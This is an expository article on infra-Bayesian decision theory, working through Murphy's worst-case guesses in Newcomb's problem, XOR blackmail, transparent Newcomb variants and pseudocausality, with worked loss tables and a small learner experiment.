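The Bayesian figures are for agents that always choose the machine that currently looks best. Preparing for the worst protected the agent from a badly mistaken prior, but in mostly safe worlds the agent lost about a hundred times as much this way as it did with a good prior. With Omega, the agent loses nothing by preparing for the worst, because the most pessimistic guess is the correct one.

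### Unreliable forecasts and random choices

If Omega sometimes errs, an agent that takes one box may find it empty and receive no infinite reward. Kosoy therefore treats an imperfect predictor as a perfect one with noise added. Murphy still makes a guess, and the agent judges him only on this guess, but the noise occasionally reverses it before the box is filled. With a 1% chance of reversal, each option has the same value as in the ordinary calculation for a 99% accurate predictor. The agent attributes an empty box to the noise and still believes the guess was correct.

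Random choice is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent in the mugging could toss coins that Murphy cannot foresee, and paid with probability 0.75. Its average reward would then be

- 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.7125 if Murphy guesses "pay", and
- 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.7125 if he guesses "refuse".

This looks much better than the 0.45 from always paying, but only because the agent counts on proving Murphy's guess wrong. With an infinite reward, every mixture of paying and refusing would look infinitely good. Kosoy avoids this by assuming that the agent cannot randomize against Omega, so Murphy's guess accounts for any coins the agent tosses.

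Some predictors forecast only the probabilities of the agent's choices, and then no single action can refute the forecast. For these, Kosoy proposed a statistical test in the form of a bet. In each round of Newcomb's problem, a gambler bets that the agent will take one box. If *p* is the probability Omega gives to one-boxing, the gambler wins 1/*p* − 1 dollars when the agent takes one box and loses $1 when it takes both. When *p* is correct, the bet is fair:

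*p* × (1/*p* − 1) − (1 − *p*) × 1 = 0.

The agent then considers a series of hypotheses. Under hypothesis *n*, the gambler's total winnings always stay below *n* dollars, and if Murphy breaks this limit, the agent gets its huge reward. If the agent always takes one box, the gambler never loses, and wins $1 a round for as long as Murphy keeps *p* at 0.5. If the limit is $100, Murphy can do this for at most 99 rounds. Over a long enough game, he has to move *p* close to 1, and the agent finds the million nearly every time.

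### A contradiction in place of a reward

In a newer version of the theory, a wrong guess is a contradiction that removes probability, and the agent no longer expects a special reward for it.

Each state of the game now holds the observations so far and a complete policy, which replaces Murphy's guess. Murphy chooses the policy at the start and again at the end of each episode. When the agent follows this policy, the rules of the original problem give the probabilities of the next observation. If the agent acts differently, the state becomes contradictory and its probability disappears.

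The probabilities of all outcomes may therefore add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a contradiction. The agent rates outcomes by their *loss*, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, and Murphy tries to maximize the expected loss. The missing probability adds nothing to the loss, so Murphy usually has a reason to avoid contradictions.

A contradiction still earns the agent some reward, because it counts as much as the best possible outcome. Suppose the agent pays in counterfactual mugging with the usual sums. If Murphy chose the policy "pay", the agent averages $4,950. If he chose "refuse", the agent gets nothing on heads, and on tails its payment produces a contradiction, which counts as $10,000, for an average of $5,000. Murphy still does better by choosing the correct policy, but only by $50. The method also depends on measuring losses from the best outcome.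 If the agent measured gains from the worst outcome, lost probability would be as bad as the worst outcome, and Murphy would look for contradictions.

**XOR blackmail** is a good test of this version, because evidential and updateless agents disagree about it. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner perfectly. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

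- The house has termites.
- The owner will pay on receiving the letter.

("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two".) An owner who would pay gets the letter when there are no termites, and one who would refuse gets it when there are:

| Policy | Letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99%: no termites, loses $1,000 | 1%: termites, loses $1,000,000 |
| Refuse | 1%: termites, loses $1,000,000 | 99%: no termites, loses nothing |

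A causal agent that has received the letter refuses to pay. An evidential agent pays, because paying would be excellent evidence that the house is sound. But the chance of termites is 1% under either policy, and a policy of paying only adds the cost of the blackmail.

To apply the newer method, let losing $1,000,000 be a loss of 1 and losing $1,000 a loss of 0.001. The expected losses are:

| | Murphy chooses "pay" | Murphy chooses "refuse" | Worst case |
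|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.01099 |
| Agent refuses | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose the agent refuses although Murphy chose "pay". The letter then arrives with probability 0.99, the agent's refusal contradicts the state, and all of this probability disappears. Only the 1% chance of termites without a letter remains, which gives a loss of 0.01. Murphy can get the same loss by choosing correctly, so he has no preference. When the agent pays, Murphy does strictly better by choosing correctly.

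The agent refuses because 0.01 is less than 0.01099. The difference of 0.00099 is $990, the average amount that an owner with a policy of paying gives the blackmailer.

One reader suspected that Kosoy's procedure was just evidential decision theory with zero credence in worlds where Omega is wrong. The two recommend the same choice in Newcomb's problem, but they differ in XOR blackmail if the evidential agent waits for the letter before it decides. An evidential agent that chose its policy before any letter arrived would also compare 0.01099 with 0.01 and refuse. Adding Murphy turns the problem into a hypothesis that a learning agent can hold alongside others. If the agent meets the blackmailer repeatedly and this hypothesis is among those it considers, it must learn to refuse in order to do nearly as well as the best policy.

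### A test with a $10 box

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner and tried it on a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and a prize of $10 for the opaque one. The agent chooses from a list of policies, each of which takes one box with some probability *p*. The predictor reads this policy, and if its accuracy is α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability

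*q* = (2α − 1)*p* + (1 − α).

A perfect predictor thus forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent does it, and one with an accuracy of 0.5 guesses at random. The agent always gets the contents of the opaque box, plus $1 when it takes both, so its expected reward is

10*q* + (1 − *p*) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)*p*.

If α is above 0.55, the last term is positive and the agent should always take one box. Below 0.55, it should always take both, and at exactly 0.55 every policy averages $5.50. With an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $2.

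The researchers varied the accuracy and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold and earned its reward. They report that the same approach also found the best policies, some of which require random choices, in versions of Death in Damascus and in a coordination game.

However, the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy before it started. The researchers say there was "nothing to be learned", and the agent's beliefs did not change during the episodes. Scoring whole policies with the formula above gives the same answers, with or without preparing for the worst case. The experiment therefore shows that the program correctly compares policies whose consequences it has been given, but not that an agent can discover from experience that a predictor is reading its policy, which is what Kosoy's guarantee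 is about. The experiment is also not a fair comparison with the value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied, because those had to learn from their rewards.

### A known program with an unknown output

In the game with Murphy, the agent and its environment are separate, and the agent never asks where its own program is running. Kosoy and Appel remove this separation in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). Their agent knows its source code and looks for where in the universe that code runs.

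A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about physics and what programs return. For example, it can connect the number that will appear on a computer's screen with the output of the program the computer is running. The agent may have Knightian uncertainty about what a program returns. To suppose that the program returns 0, the agent discards every possibility in which it returns something else.

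The agent can use the same operation to work out which programs the universe runs. In an example Filan discussed with Kosoy, the agent wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It supposes first that its program raises the left hand after seeing a red room, and then that it raises the right hand. If the physical world would look different in the two cases, the universe runs the program on that input, so the agent should expect to see a red room. If the world would look the same, the hypothesis gives the agent no reason to expect one.

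To score a policy, the agent takes these steps:

1. It supposes that its program returns what the policy prescribes.
2. It discards the parts of its hypothesis that conflict with this.
3. It finds the highest expected loss among the possibilities that remain.

It then follows the policy for which this loss is lowest. Like Taylor's robot, it is updateless about its observations.

Kosoy and Appel had to add an exception to the first step. If someone can run the program with invented memories, the agent can never trust its memories or learn anything with certainty. The agent therefore takes responsibility for its output only when the universe has also run it on every earlier stage of the same history, and only when the remembered actions are ones it would have taken. An Omega that simulates the agent to see how it would respond to tails can meet this condition, because the real agent has lived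 through everything up to the toss and the simulation continues that history. The number of copies makes no difference in this theory, so the agent, unlike a causal agent, doesn't need a credence that it is the simulated one.

Taylor's robot thus holds fixed what it knows about the output of A and supposes that it has another program, while Kosoy's agent holds its program fixed and supposes that the output is different. Kosoy's agent never has to ask which other program it would have had, and it has no reason to imagine that an unusual workshop in a richer world built it. But its hypothesis must specify which physical facts, including forecasts, go with each possible output. This specification largely replaces Taylor's distribution over alternative programs, and the agent has to learn it from evidence.

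Kosoy's agent also makes the kind of supposition that Taylor wanted to avoid. The supposition stays consistent only while the agent has not settled what its program returns. If the agent has proved that the program returns X and has removed every other possibility from its hypothesis, then when it scores a policy that prescribes Y, it discards everything that conflicts with Y and nothing is left. The expected loss is zero, so the policy looks perfect and the agent would take Y. This works much like the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it can prove it won't take. Kosoy and Appel's theory requires Knightian uncertainty about one's own future behaviour, because with ordinary probabilities most policies would appear to lead to Nirvana. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents a toy model of an agent in a quantum world. The agent has no opinion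 at all about which policy it follows, and the laws of physics supply probabilities only once a policy is given.

The theory has a stranger consequence, which Kosoy calls the *monotonicity principle*. An agent can become certain that the universe runs some program, but never that it doesn't, since a more detailed description of the world might always reveal the program somewhere. An agent that prepares for the worst case gains nothing from preferring that a program not run, because in the worst case it runs anyway. So the theory allows only preferences under which running more programs is never worse. The destruction of the universe is then the worst possible outcome, and the agent cannot prefer that a computation amounting to a suffering person stop. Kosoy considers this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knows of requires accepting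 something philosophically odd.

The requirement of uncertainty also affects anyone who wants to judge the agent from outside. If an observer with a faster computer has already worked out that the program returns X, supposing that it returns Y leaves no consistent possibilities, so the observer cannot use this method to assess Y. This is the difficulty with global accounting that led Taylor to vary the source code.

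## Differences between policies that are never put to the test

Kosoy's agent can refute a wrong forecast of what it would do in a situation only if it reaches that situation. In some problems, the wrong forecast itself prevents the agent from reaching it.

In Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, Omega's record covers only players who saw a full box B, and all of them left the $1,000 behind. Some players who found box B empty indignantly claimed that they would have left the $1,000 if the box had been full. Arbital says they are probably wrong, given Omega's accuracy in the cases that can be tested, but nobody can test theirs. *Parfit's hitchhiker* has the same structure. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and takes him to town only if she foresees that he will pay her once they arrive. If she drives off without him, he can't prove that he would have paid.

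### The full-box form

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* applies the newer version of Kosoy's method, where a wrong guess removes probability, to two forms of the transparent problem. The *full-box form* is Drescher's version with a perfect Omega, who fills box B if and only if the agent would one-box upon seeing it full. The loss is 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. The four policies then compare as follows:

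| If box B is empty | If box B is full | Payoff with Omega | Loss with Omega | Worst-case loss with Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | one-box | $1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |
| one-box | two-box | $0 | 1 | 1 |
| two-box | one-box | $1,000,000 | 0 | 0.999 |
| two-box | two-box | $1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

With Omega, only the response to a full box separates the good policies from the bad ones. With Murphy, only the response to an empty box matters. Take the third policy, which one-boxes if box B is full and would earn $1,000,000 from Omega:

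1. Murphy guesses that the agent two-boxes whatever it sees.
2. Box B is therefore empty.
3. The agent two-boxes, as its policy prescribes for an empty box.
4. This agrees with Murphy's guess, so there is no contradiction and no probability disappears.
5. The agent gets $1,000, a loss of 0.999.

Murphy was wrong about what the agent would do with a full box, but the agent never sees one. Murphy can do the same with the first policy by guessing "one-box if empty, two-box if full". The agent then takes an empty box and gets nothing, a loss of 1. Since 0.999 is less than 1, an agent following the worst-case rule two-boxes when box B is empty and is indifferent about what to do when box B is full. An agent that learns in this game comes to expect an empty box whatever its policy, although a policy of one-boxing on a full box would have earned $1,000,000 from Omega every time.

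### The empty-box form

In the *empty-box form*, a perfect Omega leaves box B empty if and only if the agent would two-box on seeing it empty. The best possible payoff is now $1,001,000, which has a loss of 0. A payoff of $1,000,000 has a loss of about 0.001, and a payoff of $1,000 has a loss of 1.

| If box B is empty | If box B is full | Payoff with Omega | Worst-case loss with Murphy |
|---|---|---|---|
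| one-box | one-box | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| one-box | two-box | $1,001,000 | 0 |
| two-box | one-box | $1,000 | 1 |
| two-box | two-box | $1,000 | 1 |

Here both columns favour the same policy, which is to one-box if box B is empty and two-box if it is full. One-boxing on an empty box would earn the agent nothing, but Omega never shows it an empty box, because it would one-box. If Murphy guesses that the agent would two-box on an empty box, he has to show it one, and the agent proves him wrong by taking only that box.

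In both forms, the agent accepts a worse result in one situation to influence whether that situation occurs. In the empty-box form, the agent is trying to prevent a bad situation, and a wrong guess puts it in that situation, where it can refute the guess. In the full-box form, the agent is trying to bring about a good situation, and a wrong guess keeps it out of that situation, so it can't refute the guess there.

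### Pseudocausality

*Pseudocausality* is the condition that separates the two forms. Roughly, a problem satisfies it if every suboptimal policy acts differently from every optimal policy in some event that has positive probability under the suboptimal policy.

A history is *compatible* with a policy if the policy prescribes every action in it, with no restriction on the observations. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π\* such that every policy π is also optimal if all the histories that can occur under π are compatible with π\*.

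The full-box form has two optimal policies, and both fail the test:

- Suppose π\* one-boxes whatever it sees. An agent that one-boxes on an empty box and two-boxes on a full one always finds box B empty and takes it alone. This history is compatible with π\*, but the agent gets nothing.
- Suppose π\* two-boxes on an empty box and one-boxes on a full one. An agent that always two-boxes finds box B empty and takes both boxes. This is also compatible with π\*, but the agent gets only $1,000.

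In the empty-box form, the only optimal policy is to one-box on an empty box and two-box on a full one. An agent that always one-boxes sees a full box and takes only that box, which contradicts this policy. The other two kinds of agent see an empty box and take both boxes, which also contradicts it. So the empty-box form is pseudocausal.

A theorem in *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* concerns an agent that faces the same problem repeatedly and gives each round γ times the weight of the one before. If the problem is pseudocausal, then as γ approaches 1, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee against Murphy approaches the lowest possible loss with Omega. Any family of policies that becomes optimal against Murphy in this limit also becomes optimal with Omega.

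The proof rests on how quickly Murphy's harmful guesses use up probability:

1. Murphy can always guess correctly, so no policy has a lower loss against him than with Omega.
2. Suppose the agent follows π\* in every round. Pseudocausality ensures that each guess either does no more harm than a correct one or has some chance of producing a contradiction.
3. Murphy has finitely many guesses that matter. So there is a number *s* below 1 such that at most a share *s* of the probability survives any harmful guess.
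4. After *m* harmful guesses, at most *s* to the power *m* is left. If *s* is 0.9, less than 1% survives 44 of them.
5. An agent with γ close to 1 gives little weight to any 44 rounds, so Murphy can do it little harm before the probability runs out.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose well in a single round, because Murphy may gain more from a harmful guess than he loses through the contradiction. It also doesn't apply to problems that fail the condition.

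### A small chance of a full box

The full-box form becomes pseudocausal if Omega sometimes makes a mistake. Suppose Omega still fills box B with probability ε when the agent would two-box on a full box. If ε is above 0.999, two-boxing is the better policy, because box B would nearly always be full anyway. Below that, the agent should one-box on a full box.

Losses now range from 0 for $1,001,000 to 1 for nothing, so $1,000 is a loss of β = 1 − 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.999, and $1,000,000 is a loss of about 0.001. Two agents both two-box when the box is empty. When it is full, one two-boxes and the other one-boxes. Murphy guesses that both always two-box.

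For the agent that always two-boxes, this guess is correct. It gets $1,000 with probability 1 − ε and $1,001,000 with probability ε, so its average loss is β(1 − ε) however long the game lasts. For the other agent, a full box is a chance to contradict Murphy. The only histories that survive *n* rounds are those in which box B was empty every time. They have a total probability of (1 − ε)ⁿ, which gives an average loss per round of

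β(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.01, the losses are:

| Rounds | Always two-box | One-box on a full box, Murphy always wrong | One-box on a full box, Murphy's best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| 100 | 0.989 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 | 0.00004 | 0.037 |
| 100,000 | 0.989 | 0 (to many decimals) | 0.001 |

The two agents tie in a one-round game, and one-boxing on a full box is already better in a game of two. In long games, Murphy does better if he doesn't guess wrongly every time. In a game of 1,000 rounds, his best plan is to guess wrongly about 100 times and correctly the rest of the time. In games of about 99,000 rounds or more, he should guess correctly from the start, and the agent then has the same loss of 0.001 as with Omega.

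How long this takes depends on ε. Over a long game, Murphy can use wrong guesses to inflict at most the equivalent of about 0.37/ε bad rounds on the agent, which is 37 rounds for an error rate of 1% and 3,700 for an error rate of 0.01%. With a perfect Omega, there is no limit, however many rounds they play.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal beliefs

Kosoy and Appel use the same idea to sort an agent's beliefs by how its policy can affect what happens.

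With a *causal* belief, the agent's policy matters only through the actions the agent takes. Slot machines are an example, even if the agent doesn't know their odds. Each environment the agent considers possible defines a response to any action the agent might take.

With a *pseudocausal* belief, one can think of Murphy as choosing a complete history in advance, including the agent's actions. The agent's policy matters because it rules out histories that contradict it. For example, an owner who refuses to pay the blackmailer rules out every history in which a letter arrives and the owner pays. But if everything that happens under one policy is compatible with another, the same things could also happen under the other. Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail both allow pseudocausal beliefs.

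An *acausal* belief can depend on the policy in any way, including on what the policy prescribes in situations that have no chance of occurring. The full-box form with a perfect Omega requires such a belief. Each kind of belief includes the one before it as a special case.

This use of "pseudocausal" is stricter than the definition above, because it compares all policies and ignores how good they are. The empty-box form meets the looser condition but not the stricter one. An agent that always one-boxes finds box B full and takes it alone. That behavior is compatible with two-boxing on an empty box, yet an agent that two-boxes on an empty box never finds box B full. The failure is harmless because it concerns a good outcome, which Murphy wouldn't choose even if he could. Kosoy has since kept the name "pseudocausal" for the stricter condition and calls problems that meet the looser one "stable".

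An agent playing against Murphy can handle acausal beliefs by occasionally acting at random, with Omega arranging the boxes accordingly, so that it sometimes faces a full box whatever Murphy has guessed. Alternatively, it can assume that every wrong guess has at least an infinitesimal chance of being exposed. This assumption requires the infinite reward from the older version of the theory, because an infinitesimal chance of a finite reward wouldn't deter Murphy.

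Kosoy has argued that a remedy may be unnecessary. A learning agent has to discard a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out entirely. It would then act on its other hypotheses, so one can't expect it to keep following a policy that was best only according to the discarded one. She therefore leaned towards making pseudocausality a condition for a fair problem. A critic replied that he expected learning agents to solve such problems despite this difficulty. He also took the failure in the full-box form as evidence that the infinite reward merely returns the answer built into the problem.

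Kosoy later corrected herself, saying that pseudocausality isn't quite the right condition for the physicalist version of her theory, in which the agent looks for where the universe runs its program. That agent would one-box in a repeated full-box problem, but she described another problem where it may do worse than an updateless agent. A light is always red, and Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would one-box after seeing a green light and pressing at least one of two buttons. An updateless agent plans to one-box after green, sees red, and takes both boxes with the million inside. The physicalist agent may plan to two-box even after green, because a green light would make it doubt everything it believed about the world.

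### Code the robot will never read

The robot in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* reads only its own source code listing, but its policy also prescribes a response to every other listing. Neither Taylor nor Kosoy has applied pseudocausality to those other responses, so the following argument extends their ideas.

In the battery example, robots that take Y after reading their own listing earn 100, and the rest earn 10. Program A takes X after every listing, while D takes X only after "A". The programs differ only after listings that A's robot never reads, but D's robot gets the battery and A's does not.

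D therefore fails the test for π\*, because reading "A" and taking X is compatible with D's policy. But the problem is still pseudocausal because program B takes Y after every listing, while the robots that earn only 10 all take X after the listing they read.

Taylor's way of scoring policies gives 100 to both B and D, but only B's policy guarantees 100 against Murphy. If the robot has D's policy, Murphy can guess A's policy and show it "A". The robot then takes X, as he guessed, and earns 10. If it has B's policy, it takes Y after reading "A", which contradicts his guess. So a robot that prepares for the worst should also choose a good response to listings it doesn't expect to read. Choosing one doesn't reduce what the robot earns, and it stops Murphy from treating the robot as one with a worse program.

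Suppose the maker changes her rule and gives the battery to robots that *would* take Y after reading "Z", the listing of a program she never installs. The best policy is to take Y after "Z" and X after everything else, which is worth 110. But for any policy that earns the battery, there is a second policy that differs only in taking X after "Z". A robot with the second policy gets no battery, and everything it reads and does is compatible with the first. The problem is therefore not pseudocausal. Murphy can guess that the robot would take X after "Z" and withhold the battery, and the robot can't prove him wrong because it never reads "Z". The robot can guarantee at most 10, which it also gets by taking X after every listing.

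Taylor's robot still assigns 110 to the best policy if it knows the maker's rule, because it only has to work out what happens to robots with other programs. Kosoy's robot would need some chance of reading "Z". A prankster who showed "Z" to one robot in a hundred would create that chance, as Omega's mistakes do in the full-box form. But then no robot could be sure that the listing in front of it was its own, and Taylor's argument requires that certainty.
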